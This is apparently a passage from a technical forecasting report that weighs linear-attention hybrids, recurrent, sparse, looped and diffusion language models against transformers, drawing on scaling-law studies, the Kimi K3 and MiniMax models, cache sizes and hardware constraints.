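Zhang and colleagues also fitted scaling laws to five sizes of each architecture, from 653 million to 1.7 billion active parameters, and found that Kimi Linear was about 1.16 times as compute-efficient as full attention. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, that gain equals about one month of growth. The runs cover roughly 1.5 × 10²⁰ to 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a factor of ten, which is too narrow a range to show whether the two architectures' scaling exponents differ. If the same factor held for Kimi K3,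 linear attention would account for only about a sixth of that model's reported 2.5-fold gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, the model's other changes include a new way for each layer to draw on earlier ones.

At the smallest of the five sizes, they varied the share of linear layers while keeping the compute the same.

| Linear layers per full-attention layer | Validation perplexity |
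|---|---|
| None | 5.77 |
| 1 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 5.82 |

The hybrid loses its advantage when full attention becomes rare, and at a ratio of 15 to one it does worse than a model that uses only full attention. This result supports version A of the forecasting question, which requires a competitive hybrid, much more than version B, which excludes full attention.

Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, carried out a more thorough comparison at the Allen Institute for AI. Their scaling law separates the effect of the number of parameters N from that of the number of training tokens D:

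L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

One study compared a transformer, a hybrid with three Gated DeltaNet layers per attention layer, and a model with only Gated DeltaNet layers. Each architecture was trained at seven sizes, from 60 million to one billion parameters, and measured after 10 to 160 tokens per parameter. All the models had the same data and optimizer settings.

When Merrill and colleagues let all five quantities in the formula vary, the uncertainty was too large to distinguish the architectures. They then set both exponents to 0.22 for every architecture, and the hybrid's data coefficient B was clearly lower than the transformer's, at 83.7 against 94.9. If E and A are equal, this 12% reduction means the hybrid needs about 1.8 times fewer tokens, because the formula raises the ratio of the coefficients to the power 1/0.22. Their own projections, which also reflect the other differences between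 the fits, rise from 1.3 times fewer tokens at one billion parameters to 1.9 times fewer at 70 billion.

The evidence for a growing gain is weak, though. Setting the exponents equal assumes that neither architecture improves faster with scale, but whether one does is the most important question at the frontier. Without that assumption, the projected losses at 10²² FLOP are 2.267 for the hybrid and 2.308 for the transformer, and the 95% interval for the difference includes zero.

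A larger run gives more direct evidence. Merrill and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter hybrid on about six trillion tokens and compared it with Olmo 3, a transformer of almost the same size. The hybrid matched Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, a roughly 1.5-fold gain in token efficiency. It matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, another exam-style test, with 49% fewer, a roughly twofold gain. The scaling laws had predicted the final loss of both models to within 0.3%. But they overestimated the loss of a 32-billion-parameter transformer by 0.03, as much as the difference between the losses of the two smaller models (2.14 and 2.17).

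Olmo 3 also uses full attention in only a quarter of its layers. In the rest, each token attends only to a window of 4,096 tokens, and the hybrid replaces exactly those layers with recurrent ones. The result shows that recurrent layers can beat windowed attention, but not how a hybrid would compare with a model that uses full attention in every layer. Zhang and colleagues made that comparison and found a smaller gain, although differences in data, model size and type of linear layer could also explain why it was smaller.

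A 1.5- to twofold gain in training efficiency is worth three to five months of growth in frontier compute, while a 77-fold gain would be worth 2.7 years. A laboratory that stayed with LSTMs in 2017 would have fallen far behind. A fast, forced switch is less likely now, because a laboratory that ignores hybrids can make up the difference by spending somewhat more.

### Models without attention

Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of a purely recurrent challenger, *xLSTM Scaling Laws*. It comprised 672 training runs, 380 with xLSTM and 292 with transformers, from 80 million to seven billion parameters and from 2.8 × 10¹⁸ to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. In the main comparison, which used sequences of 8,192 tokens, xLSTM had a lower loss than the transformer for the same compute over the whole range. The curves of loss against compute kept their slopes even when small models were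 trained on far more data than is optimal, a common practice because small models take less compute to run.

This range is much wider than the one for Kimi Linear, so it is good evidence that a recurrent model can match or beat a transformer on average loss. The xLSTM's advantage probably comes from needing less compute to train than a transformer of the same size, which leaves compute for a larger model. When Beck and colleagues chose the best model size for each compute budget, the xLSTM models had more parameters than the transformers. Both types fell close to a single line relating loss to size, so an xLSTM has about the same loss as a transformer of the same size.

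How much compute this frees depends on the context length and the model's width. In a standard transformer layer of width d, full attention over T tokens takes roughly T/(12d) times as much compute as the rest of the layer. For 8,192 tokens, that is 67% at a width of 1,024, 17% at 4,096 and 10% at 7,168. If a challenger's only advantage is that it processes context with less compute, that advantage should shrink as models get wider, unless they also train on longer texts. At a million tokens and a width of 7,168, attention would take almost 12 times as much compute as the rest of the network.

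The results for Merrill and colleagues' purely recurrent model are more mixed. At one billion parameters, they project a gain of 0.82, where a value below 1 means the model needs more training data than a transformer to reach the same loss. At 70 billion parameters, they project a gain of 1.7, but a model that size would be 70 times as large as the largest one in the fit. Neither this study nor that of Beck and colleagues, which measured only loss and speed, shows that a model without attention competes on the tasks people use language models for.

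### An under-tuned baseline

Most of these comparisons come from people who developed the challenger or had decided to use it, so they had more reason to tune it than to tune the transformer. Melis and colleagues showed in 2017 that equal tuning can reverse a ranking. The measured differences between hybrids and transformers are now small enough that a single design choice can also reverse one. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, changing the function in the hybrid's output gate raised its perplexity from 5.65 to 5.81, which is worse than full attention's 5.77.

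An under-tuned transformer should have a worse curve than other researchers' transformers trained on similar data. Beck and colleagues did well on one such check, since the optimal size of their transformers grew with compute at the same rate that an independent group had found. But a fair comparison would use the best transformer a laboratory could train today. Theirs follows the 2023 design of Llama 2, without mixture-of-experts, and they took the training recipe for both architectures from an earlier xLSTM model.

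An old baseline can also create the appearance of steady progress. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the advantage of mixture-of-experts transformers over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, only because training runs get larger. The same models' advantage over ordinary transformers stays constant at about twofold.

### Short contexts

Zhang and colleagues fitted their scaling laws to models with a context of 4,096 tokens, where attention is a small part of the total compute. Such a test mostly measures whether replacing attention does any harm, and can show little of the compute saved. *CoWindow Attention* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) shows how much context length matters. Its design is a form of sparse attention in which all heads see the most recent tokens and the start of the text, while each head covers a different stretch of the text in between. Together the heads can reach every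 earlier token.

They trained models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found that perplexity stayed close to that of full attention. At 14 billion parameters, the sparse design reduced total training compute by 3.1% with a context of 4,000 tokens and by 28.5% with 32,000. These correspond to gains of 1.03 and 1.4 for the same model at nearly the same quality. A comparison that reports a single context length can therefore make a challenger look pointless or impressive, and a reader should check that the length resembles what the finished model will handle. (Shi and colleagues' design would not count under version A or B, since it uses softmax attention and still keeps the whole cache.)

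The error can also go the other way. A recurrent model may do well on short texts because its state has not yet filled up, so evaluators need to increase the length until the challenger or the baseline starts to fail. At 4,000 tokens, Olmo 3 scored 95.8 on RULER and the hybrid scored 92.8. At 64,000 tokens, the hybrid led by six points, 76.9 to 70.9, using the same method of extending the context as Olmo 3. Merrill and colleagues' headline gain of 14.1 points at that length comes from a version of the hybrid that used a different method.

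### Good loss and weak recall

Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens don't require the model to look up an exact detail from much earlier. Suppose one token in a hundred does, and the challenger gives the right answer a probability of 50% while the transformer gives it 99%. This raises the challenger's average loss by only 0.007. A small improvement on the other 99 tokens would hide a failure that users would notice at once.

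In one example, from Merrill and colleagues, a purely recurrent model had a lower loss than the transformer for the same compute at small scale. They then trained small models on a synthetic task in which a program assigns values to a list of bits and the model has to report one of them. The transformer and the hybrid were nearly perfect at every length. The recurrent model got 83% right with 64 bits and 68% with 128, where guessing gives 50%.

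Theory gives reasons to expect this pattern. Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, studied a prediction problem that they could divide into separate skills. To find an item by its content, the state space models they analysed needed exponentially greater width to keep errors growing as slowly as with softmax attention. However, the state space models needed less memory to combine pieces of evidence at known positions. A single loss figure averages over such strengths and weaknesses, weighted by how often each occurs in the test text.

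A recall test should use pairs that the model can't have memorised, and it should get harder in steps. In one such test at 8,000 tokens, Shi and colleagues' design scored 89.73% and full attention 89.97%. When they gave all heads the same distant stretch of text instead of different ones, accuracy fell substantially, although each head saw as many tokens as before. Recall tests don't catch every weakness. For example, MiniMax found that a hybrid's weakness in multi-step reasoning became clear only at larger scale.

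### FLOP, time and money

Architectures that use equal FLOP can take different amounts of time to train, because chips are fastest at multiplying large matrices. An architecture that needs fewer operations can even take longer if it uses the chips inefficiently. The simplest way to check whether a reported gain in FLOP holds up in practice is to compare training tokens per second on the same hardware. Merrill and colleagues adjusted the shape of their hybrid so that its speed in early tests matched or slightly exceeded Olmo 3's. At that stage, its saving in tokens was therefore also a saving in time.

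Speed measurements for a single component can also mislead. On eight chips with 128,000 tokens, Shi and colleagues' attention method ran 7.4 times faster than full attention in the forward pass and 8.6 times faster in the backward pass. These figures cover only the attention operation. If attention takes 40% of training time and becomes eight times faster, the whole run becomes only about 1.5 times faster.

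Training compute also leaves out the time and memory needed to run the model, which is where linear attention saves most. Zhang and colleagues report that Kimi Linear generates text up to six times faster than full attention with a million tokens of context, partly because its smaller cache lets a chip serve more requests at once. Beck and colleagues found that with a prompt of 16,000 tokens, xLSTM produced its first token in 30% to 50% less time than a transformer of the same size. At that prompt length, their largest xLSTM also generated each later token faster than their smallest transformer. They measured this on one GPU with one request at a time, so a commercial service would get different figures.

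Kimi Linear's gain of 1.16 saves about 14% of the training compute, while generating tokens six times as fast could cut the cost of each token by as much as 83% in very long conversations. A laboratory that expects to serve many such conversations could sensibly choose a hybrid even if it had no advantage in training.

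## Where the alternatives stand in the largest models

In controlled runs, hybrids did slightly better than transformers, while models without attention reached a good loss but recalled details poorly. The sizes of released models follow the same order. Kimi K3, which uses linear attention, has 2.8 trillion parameters and was by far the largest open-weight model when it came out in July 2026. The well-known models with no attention at all have 7 to 14 billion.

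The table uses mid-October 2026 figures from an online gallery of open models kept by Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning. The gallery lists each model's layers, release date and score on the Intelligence Index, which the company Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. Training compute depends on the number of training tokens, so the fourth column gives the compute per 10 trillion tokens, at six FLOP per active parameter per token. The last column gives the best score of any open model in the gallery released by the date of the model in that row.

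| Model, 2026 | Parameters, total and active | Layers that mix tokens | FLOP per 10 trillion tokens | Score | Best open score then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, February | 397B, 17B | 45 linear, 15 full | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 21.4 | 22.8 |
| Kimi K2.6, April | 1T, 32B | 61 full | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| Ling 2.6, April | 1T, 63B | 70 linear, 10 full | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 17.0 | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, April | 1.6T, 49B | 61 sparse or compressed | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | 36.0 | 36.0 |
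| Nemotron 3 Ultra, June | 550B, 55B | 48 Mamba-2, 12 full | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 22.9 | 36.0 |
| Kimi K3, July | 2.8T, 104B | 69 linear, 24 full | 6.2 × 10²⁴ | 43.6 | 43.6 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro-RL, September | 1.02T, 42B | 60 window, 10 full | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 46.3 | 46.3 |

Between April and September, a full-attention model, a sparse-attention model, a hybrid, and a model that mixes windowed and full attention each held the top score among open models at some point.

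Kimi K3 is probably further from frontier scale than its parameter count suggests. If it was trained on 26.7 trillion tokens, as many as the SOOFI Consortium used for its small German-English hybrid, Soofi S, its training took 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is about a thirtieth of the estimate for Grok 4, whereas versions A and B of the forecasting question require a tenth.

### Inside Kimi K3

Kimi K3 repeats a block of three linear layers and one full-attention layer. The linear layers use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which Moonshot AI first released in October 2025 in the 48-billion-parameter Kimi Linear. Raschka describes K3 as essentially a scaled-up production version of that model. Moonshot AI went from this small public test to K3, the largest open model, in nine months. Basic linear attention had appeared six years before K3.

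KDA fixes two faults of plain linear attention, which can only add to its memory. Suppose a meeting in a text is set for noon and later moved to three o'clock. Both times are stored under nearly the same key, so the memory holds the sum of their values, and a later query returns an equal mixture of the two. KDA's delta rule subtracts what the memory already returns for a key before writing the new value. At a write strength β of 1, only three o'clock remains, while at 0.5 the query returns half of each value.

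The delta rule still leaves interference between different keys. If two keys of length one have a dot product of 0.3, and their values v₁ and v₂ are written in that order at full strength, the second key returns exactly v₂, whereas plain linear attention would return v₂ + 0.3v₁. But the first key returns 0.91v₁ + 0.3v₂, so the interference now falls on the older entry. This is a sensible trade if recent information matters more, and it is one reason a hybrid keeps some layers that can look up old tokens exactly.

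The other fault is that plain linear attention never forgets, so stale entries pile up. KDA shrinks the old memory just before it applies the delta rule:

S̃ₜ = Sₜ₋₁ Diag(aₜ), then Sₜ = S̃ₜ + βₜ(vₜ − S̃ₜkₜ)kₜᵀ

Here aₜ is a list of 128 decay rates between zero and one, one for each entry of the key, and the layer recomputes it for every token. The Gated DeltaNet layers in the Qwen models have only one rate per head. A rate of 0.99 leaves 37% of an entry after 100 tokens and practically nothing after 1,000, while 0.9999 leaves 90% after 1,000. Having 128 rates lets one part of a head's memory hold a name for thousands of tokens while another part clears every sentence, whereas a single rate makes everything in the head fade at the same speed. A layer with 96 heads has 12,288 separate rates instead of 96.

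Short convolutions also blend each token's query, key and value with those of the few tokens just before it. They need three small caches per layer, and codepointer notes that these are fixed in size, like the main memory.

The 24 full-attention layers use multi-head latent attention (MLA), which compares each token with every earlier one but stores the keys and values in compressed form. K3 needs 27 KiB of cache per token, against 68.6 KiB for Kimi K2, which has 61 MLA layers and no linear ones. K3's MLA layers receive no explicit information about token positions, so the model tracks word order mostly through the KDA layers, whose memory depends on the order in which tokens arrive.

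### What the factor of 2.5 includes

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* reports a 2.5-fold gain in scaling efficiency over Kimi K2, which comes from KDA combined with several other changes. One of them is attention residuals, which let a layer weight the outputs of earlier blocks instead of just adding them up. Raschka reports that attention residuals improve the loss slightly but consistently and add about 4% to the cost of training. K3 also changes the mixture of experts by compressing each token's vector before sending it to the experts.

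To measure linear attention's contribution, Moonshot would have to retrain K3 with full attention in all 93 layers and everything else unchanged. The closest available estimate is the factor of 1.16 from the Kimi Linear experiments, which would make linear attention a small part of the gain. Raschka likewise warns in *Hybrid attention* that data, numerical precision and optimized code affect any hybrid's quality and speed, so both are weak evidence about the mix of layers without a matched comparison.

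The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) describes K3's scaling efficiency as 2.5 times more "intelligence per unit of compute". The phrase is easy to misread, but presumably means that K3's recipe needs 2.5 times less compute for the same result. At a scaling exponent of 0.05, using 2.5 times as much compute lowers the reducible loss by about 4.5%.

### How close Kimi K3 came to the leaders

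When K3 was released, Moonshot AI said the model's overall performance trailed two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but was consistently ahead of the other models tested. By October, K3's score of 43.6 was well below those of the leading models, including Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on October 23, closed most of that distance. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, behind only Opus 5.5. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53. Willison adds that no open-weight model had come this close to the frontier before. Newer closed models have since made the ranking out of date, but for a while the second-highest-scoring model on a major independent index used linear attention in three quarters of its attention layers.

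Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra.

Moonshot made K3.1 Pro from K3 by giving it much more post-training (the training that follows the main run) and replacing its full attention with sparse attention. Together, these changes raised the score by 11 points, if both scores come from the same version of the index. Other developers have achieved gains as large without changing their models' layers.

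| Same text layers, more or better training | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro to V2.6-Pro-RL, April to September 2026 | 26.0 | 46.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Super to 3.5 Super VL, March to October 2026 | 12.8 | 26.5 |
| Qwen3.6 27B to Qwen3.8 27B, April to August 2026 | 21.4 | 33.7 |

These jumps are many times larger than the gaps between the best open models of different designs. In mid-October the best hybrid scored 43.6, the best model with windows and selected tokens scored 43.7, and the best with windows and full attention scored 46.3. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score is therefore poor evidence that linear attention is better than full attention, but good evidence that a model can use it in most layers and still compete, which is the question in version A. K3.1 Pro also beat three closed flagships on its release day, so it would very likely pass version A's capability test, which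 requires only the level of the best model six months earlier. It is doubtful whether its training compute meets version A's requirement.

### The other hybrids

Alibaba first tried its hybrid outside its main series, in Qwen3-Next, an 80-billion-parameter model released in September 2025 with 36 linear layers and 12 attention layers. Five months later, it used the same three-to-one ratio in the main series, in Qwen3.5. Two models with other attention designs came out within a week of Qwen3.5. Z.ai's GLM-5, with sparse attention and 40 billion active parameters, came out on February 11, 2026 and scores 21.8. MiniMax M2.5, with full attention and 10 billion active parameters, came out a day later and scores 22.8. Qwen3.5, with 17 billion active parameters, came out on February 16 and scores 21.4. The close release dates make the three easier to compare, but they also differ in training and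 size.

Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra is the largest model built mostly on Mamba layers. It has four Mamba-2 layers for every attention layer and stores 12 KiB per token, less than half as much as Kimi K3. But it scored 13 points lower than DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was six weeks older and had fewer active parameters. The smaller Nemotron Super's score later jumped, which suggests that training caused much of the deficit.

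InclusionAI, the AI group of the Chinese company Ant, went furthest in replacing full attention at the trillion-parameter scale. Ling 2.5 and 2.6 have seven linear layers for every full-attention layer and use an older mechanism called Lightning Attention. On this index, Ling 2.6 scored ten points below Kimi K2.6, the best open model at the time, and 19 below DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out a day later. The comparison puts Ling 2.6 at a disadvantage because it belongs to a line of models that answer without long written reasoning, which lowers their scores. The Ling team reports 3.5 times the throughput of Kimi K2 on texts of 32,000 tokens, but Raschka points out that this figure reflects the whole serving system and not Lightning Attention alone.

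InclusionAI then replaced Lightning Attention with KDA in Ling 3.0 Flash, released in August 2026. The model has five linear layers per attention layer, so attention layers became more common again. Upstage in South Korea had adopted KDA two weeks earlier for Solar Open 2, and Z.ai followed at the end of August with GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 320 billion parameters and scores 41.8. Within a year of KDA's publication, three developers besides Moonshot had released models that use it, which is better evidence of its value than Moonshot's own use.

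Z.ai may not keep using linear attention, though. In December, Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* listed the newer GLM-5.4 under sparse and windowed attention but not linear attention.

### Sparse attention as a rival

DeepSeek introduced its sparse attention in September 2025 with the experimental model V3.2-Exp. The method adds a small component called an indexer, which ranks all the earlier tokens for each new token. The attention layer then computes softmax attention over only the 2,048 highest-ranked tokens. The indexer takes little compute, but the amount still grows with the square of the text's length, so in GLM-5.2 Z.ai reuses each indexer's selection in the next three layers.

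Selecting tokens doesn't shrink the cache, so DeepSeek V3.2 stores 68.6 KiB per token, the same as V3. V4 also reduces memory use by compressing the stored entries. V4-Pro needs 7.7 KiB per token, and V4.1-Flash, in which many layers share their stored keys and values, needs 3.1 KiB.

| Model | Cache per token | Cache for 1,048,576 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7, full attention | 368 KiB | 368 GiB |
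| Kimi K2, full attention with MLA | 68.6 KiB | 68.6 GiB |
| Kimi K3, hybrid | 27 KiB | 27 GiB |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, hybrid with sparse attention | 11 KiB | 11 GiB |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, compressed attention | 7.7 KiB | 7.7 GiB |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, compressed and shared | 3.1 KiB | 3.1 GiB |

The first two models do not accept texts that long, so their totals are only for comparison. DeepSeek V4-Pro has no linear layers, yet it needs less than a third of Kimi K3's cache. Saving memory has been one of the main reasons to leave softmax attention, but a modified transformer now saves more than the leading hybrid does. A hybrid that used V4's compression in its remaining attention layers would store even less.

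Seven developers in the gallery have moved their large models away from full attention since 2025. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Tencent, Mistral and MiniMax switched to sparse attention, while Alibaba and Moonshot switched to hybrids. One likely reason more developers chose sparse attention is that they can add it to a finished model. DeepSeek's V3.2 kept V3's design and size, and Moonshot made its switch between K3 and K3.1 Pro without a new main training run. The start-up NaiveAI did the same to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, replacing its nine full-attention layers.

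The largest open models are therefore moving away from full attention, but mostly to other forms of softmax attention. Even the most radical hybrids have a cache that grows with the text. Alibaba's experimental Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 36 linear layers and 12 sparse ones, and scores 39.8 with only 6 billion active parameters. It fails version B for the same reason as K3.1 Pro.

### Recurrent, looped and diffusion models

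Of the 138 models in Raschka's gallery in early December, 32 had linear-attention, Mamba or similar recurrent layers. Only one, xLSTM 7B, had no self-attention. It came out in March 2025 after training on 2.3 trillion tokens, which took about 10²³ FLOP. Falcon Mamba, a purely recurrent model of similar size from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, used about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024, one two-thousandth of the estimated training compute for Grok 4. Some models without attention have more parameters. RWKV-4, which was trained from scratch, reached 14 billion in 2023, and Brumby, which was converted from a finished transformer, is the same size.

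The gallery gives no index score for xLSTM 7B, but a high score would be surprising for any model of that size. Olmo 3 7B, a transformer, scores 5.2. There are no purely recurrent models at frontier scale to compare with transformers, and the gap in compute is too wide for small-scale results to settle how they would perform there.

Looped models are smaller still. ByteDance's Ouro, from October 2025, has 2.6 billion parameters and sends each token through the same 48 layers four times, with a learned gate that can stop early. Four passes take as much computation as 192 layers. Each pass stores its own keys and values, so Ouro needs 1.5 MiB of cache per token, 57 times as much as Kimi K3, which has about a thousand times as many parameters. Nanbeige 4.2, a model of about 4 billion parameters from July 2026, makes two passes through 22 layers and needs 176 KiB. Looping saves parameters but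 makes the transformer's memory problem worse, which may be partly why nobody has released a very large looped model.

Diffusion models have grown faster. LLaDA, from Renmin University of China and Ant, had 8 billion parameters in February 2025 and took about 10²³ FLOP to train from scratch. LLaDA 2.0 reached 100 billion parameters by the end of that year, but Ant made it by converting a model already trained to generate text one token at a time, so most of its training was standard next-token prediction.

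The commercial diffusion models compete mainly on speed. Inception Labs reported more than 1,000 tokens per second on a single H100 for Mercury, a coding model from 2025, and followed it with Mercury 2, which can reason before it answers. Google DeepMind showed Gemini Diffusion as an experiment in May 2025 and compared it with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, one of its cheapest models at the time. The two were about equal at coding, but the diffusion model did clearly worse on hard science questions. Version C requires a score near the top of the field, and none of these models was close.

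### A count of large open models

Raschka's *Percent Active Parameters per Token* lists the size, date and attention type of the gallery's mixture-of-experts models. Together with the main gallery, it gives 44 models of at least 200 billion parameters released between January 2025 and October 17, 2026. The bracketed numbers in the table leave out models that reuse an earlier model's layers with only minor changes, such as Kimi K2.5, K2.6 and K2.7 Code, which were all trained further from K2. Windowed attention is also sparse, but it has its own column because most models that use it keep full attention in their other layers.

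| Released | Full attention only | Windows and full attention | Selected or compressed tokens | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 2 (1) | 1 (1) | 0 | 0 |
| July to December 2025 | 6 (5) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 0 |
| January to June 2026 | 6 (1) | 4 (3) | 6 (4) | 4 (3) |
| July to October 17, 2026 | 0 | 5 (3) | 4 (4) | 4 (3) |

The share of releases with full attention in every layer fell from three quarters in late 2025 to none a year later. Tencent's Hy3-preview, from April 2026, was the only new design that year to use full attention alone, and Tencent's next model dropped that approach. Hybrids rose from none to 31% of releases but have not overtaken either of the other two groups.

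Raising the threshold to 500 billion parameters leaves two hybrids in the last period and three models in each of the other two groups. One of the hybrids, Ember-1, is Kimi K3 with shorter reasoning. By December 2 the gallery had nine more models known to be above 200 billion parameters. By Raschka's categories, four use sparse attention, three combine windows with full attention, and two are hybrids (Kimi K3.1 Pro and the Russian GigaChat 4, which has 708 billion parameters). The hybrids' share of large releases thus seems to have levelled off at between a fifth and a third, though there are too few models to be sure.

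The gallery is one person's selection and has gaps. It omits Meituan's LongCat-2.0, which Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026) names alongside DeepSeek V4-Pro as China's largest model before Kimi K3, with 1.6 trillion parameters. A count of releases also gives a flagship the same weight as a model that few people use.

### What the closed laboratories use

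OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the architectures of their leading models, so the count excludes all Claude, Gemini, GPT-5 and GPT-6 models. Of the five models that Willison names at the top of the index in October, only K3.1 Pro, a hybrid, has a known design. The other four could be conventional transformers, hybrids or something nobody outside the companies has described.

The open models from two of these companies are only a hint about the designs of their closed ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, alternates sliding-window and full-attention layers, and Google's Gemma 4 31B, from April 2026, has five sliding-window layers for every full-attention layer. Neither uses linear attention. But both are small models meant for other people's hardware, and a company has little reason to give away a design that lowers its own costs. Anthropic has no model in the gallery.

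The count therefore covers only open models, and most of the large ones come from Chinese developers. It can show that a hybrid has reached a certain level, but not that the closed laboratories lack one. If each of the three closed laboratories independently had a 20% chance of already using linear attention in most layers of its best model, the chance that at least one did would be 49%. The true figure would be lower because the laboratories have similar incentives and staff move between them, so their choices aren't independent. A forecaster who assumes that no announcement means no hybrid would underestimate the probability that a switch has already happened. Their estimate for a confirmed switch by 2030 would be roughly right, because the laboratories may never disclose one.

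## Why a small-scale win may not reach the frontier

A design that wins small tests still has to run fast on existing chips, keep its advantage in a large training run, stay stable during reinforcement learning, and work with the software that serves users. The Chinese developer MiniMax had trouble with nearly all of these. In January 2025, 18 months before Kimi K3, it released a very large model that, like Kimi K3, used linear attention in most of its layers. By October it had gone back to full attention, and it published its reasons.

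### Text-01 and its small tests

MiniMax-Text-01 has 456 billion parameters and uses 45.9 billion of them per token. Seventy of its 80 layers use Lightning Attention, a fast implementation of linear attention without the delta rule, and every eighth layer uses full attention. *MiniMax-01* (2025) describes earlier tests on models of 70 million to seven billion parameters. Models with only linear layers did about as well as transformers on most tests but were poor at finding a sentence hidden in a long text. The hybrid models were better at this than the transformers.

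MiniMax then trained two 28-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts models on a trillion tokens each. The hybrid scored higher on six of eight benchmarks. On BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems, it scored 32.2 and the other model scored 28.2.

The scaling laws were less encouraging and gave a hint that the hybrid's advantage might not last at larger scales. The hybrid had lower loss throughout the tested range, but its fitted exponent was slightly smaller, at 0.0763 against 0.0798 for the transformer. Assuming that the fits measure compute in petaflop/s-days, as the model sizes imply, the hybrid's compute-equivalent gain falls from 1.85 at 10²² FLOP to 1.35 at 10²⁵, and disappears near 7 × 10²⁷. This extrapolation is unreliable because the largest test run used only about 10²² FLOP, the fits leave out the irreducible loss, and every model had the same learning rate.

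### Hardware that suits attention

Linear attention needs fewer operations than full attention on long texts, but it isn't always faster. In MiniMax's speed test with three-billion-parameter models, Lightning Attention was the only linear method that beat FlashAttention-2, a standard fast implementation of full attention. The recurrent designs Mamba-2 and HGRN2 did not beat it.

Chips calculate much faster than they can fetch data. An Nvidia H100 can do roughly 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from its main memory, so a program has to reuse each number many times to keep the chip busy. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes about 1,400 operations per byte, while multiplying one such matrix by a vector takes about one. During training, full attention consists mostly of the first kind of work, whereas linear attention consists of the second if it updates its memory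 one token at a time.

Lightning Attention gets around this by cutting the text into blocks. It compares the tokens within a block directly and passes the memory matrix only from one block to the next, so nearly all the work becomes matrix multiplication. FlashKDA, Moonshot AI's code for the linear layers in Kimi K3, also works in blocks. By SemiAnalysis' formulas, a head of width 128 with blocks of 16 tokens does about 118,000 operations per token when it reads a prompt, compared with about 115,000 when it generates one token at a time. The blocks don't reduce the arithmetic, but they put it in a form that the chip can do quickly.

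Sara Hooker named this kind of dependence in her essay *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), which argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks, for example, went decades without chips that suited them. How well a method runs on a chip also depends partly on programming, since FlashAttention and FlashKDA each made an existing method much faster on existing chips. But the incumbent gets more of this programming because more people use it.

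Chips built only for transformers would make the handicap harder to remove. In 2024 the start-up Etched announced one, called Sohu, which is designed to run transformers faster but can't run other kinds of network. Writing better code to make an alternative competitive on a GPU may take months, but no code would help it on a chip that can't run it. This is a future risk rather than a present obstacle as long as laboratories mostly use general-purpose chips.

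### M1 and reinforcement learning

In June 2025 MiniMax released M1, a reasoning model based on Text-01. The hybrid's low computing needs were especially useful during reinforcement learning, when the model has to generate huge numbers of long answers to learn from. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) estimates that M1 needed about a quarter as much computation as DeepSeek R1, a leading open transformer, to generate 100,000 tokens. The whole reinforcement-learning run took three weeks on 512 Nvidia H800 chips, which cost $534,700 to rent.

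At first, though, the reward stopped growing. In this type of training, one program generates the answers and another recalculates the probability of each token to adjust the model. The two programs should assign identical probabilities, but in M1 the correlation was only about 0.9, so the updates were partly wrong. MiniMax traced most of the error to very large values in the output layer. Calculating that layer with 32-bit numbers raised the correlation to about 0.99, and the reward began to rise.

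MiniMax hadn't seen this problem in smaller softmax models. But those models also lacked a mixture of experts, and the error came mainly from the output layer, so linear attention may not have been the cause. A second problem is more clearly linked to the architecture. When MiniMax lengthened the training texts too quickly, the gradients, which determine how far each parameter moves, could suddenly explode. MiniMax attributed this to early and late linear layers losing earlier information at different rates, and lengthened the texts more gradually, in four stages. Both problems had solutions, but a laboratory would have met them only after paying for the main training run.

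### M2 and the weakness that benchmarks missed

M2, released in October 2025, has 230 billion parameters and full attention in all 62 layers. Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, writes in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that the main reason was quality. During the development of Text-01, the hybrid had looked as good as full attention on the standard benchmarks MMLU, BBH, MATH and LongBench. At larger scale, it was clearly worse at complex multi-hop reasoning, or combining several facts to reach an answer, such as finding a company's owner in one document and the owner's home town in another.

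Small errors add up in tasks that require several facts. If a model retrieves each fact correctly 99% of the time, it gets four in a row right 96% of the time. At 95% per fact, it gets all four right only 81% of the time. On a benchmark that needs one fact per question, the two models would differ by four points, and a better result elsewhere could easily hide that gap.

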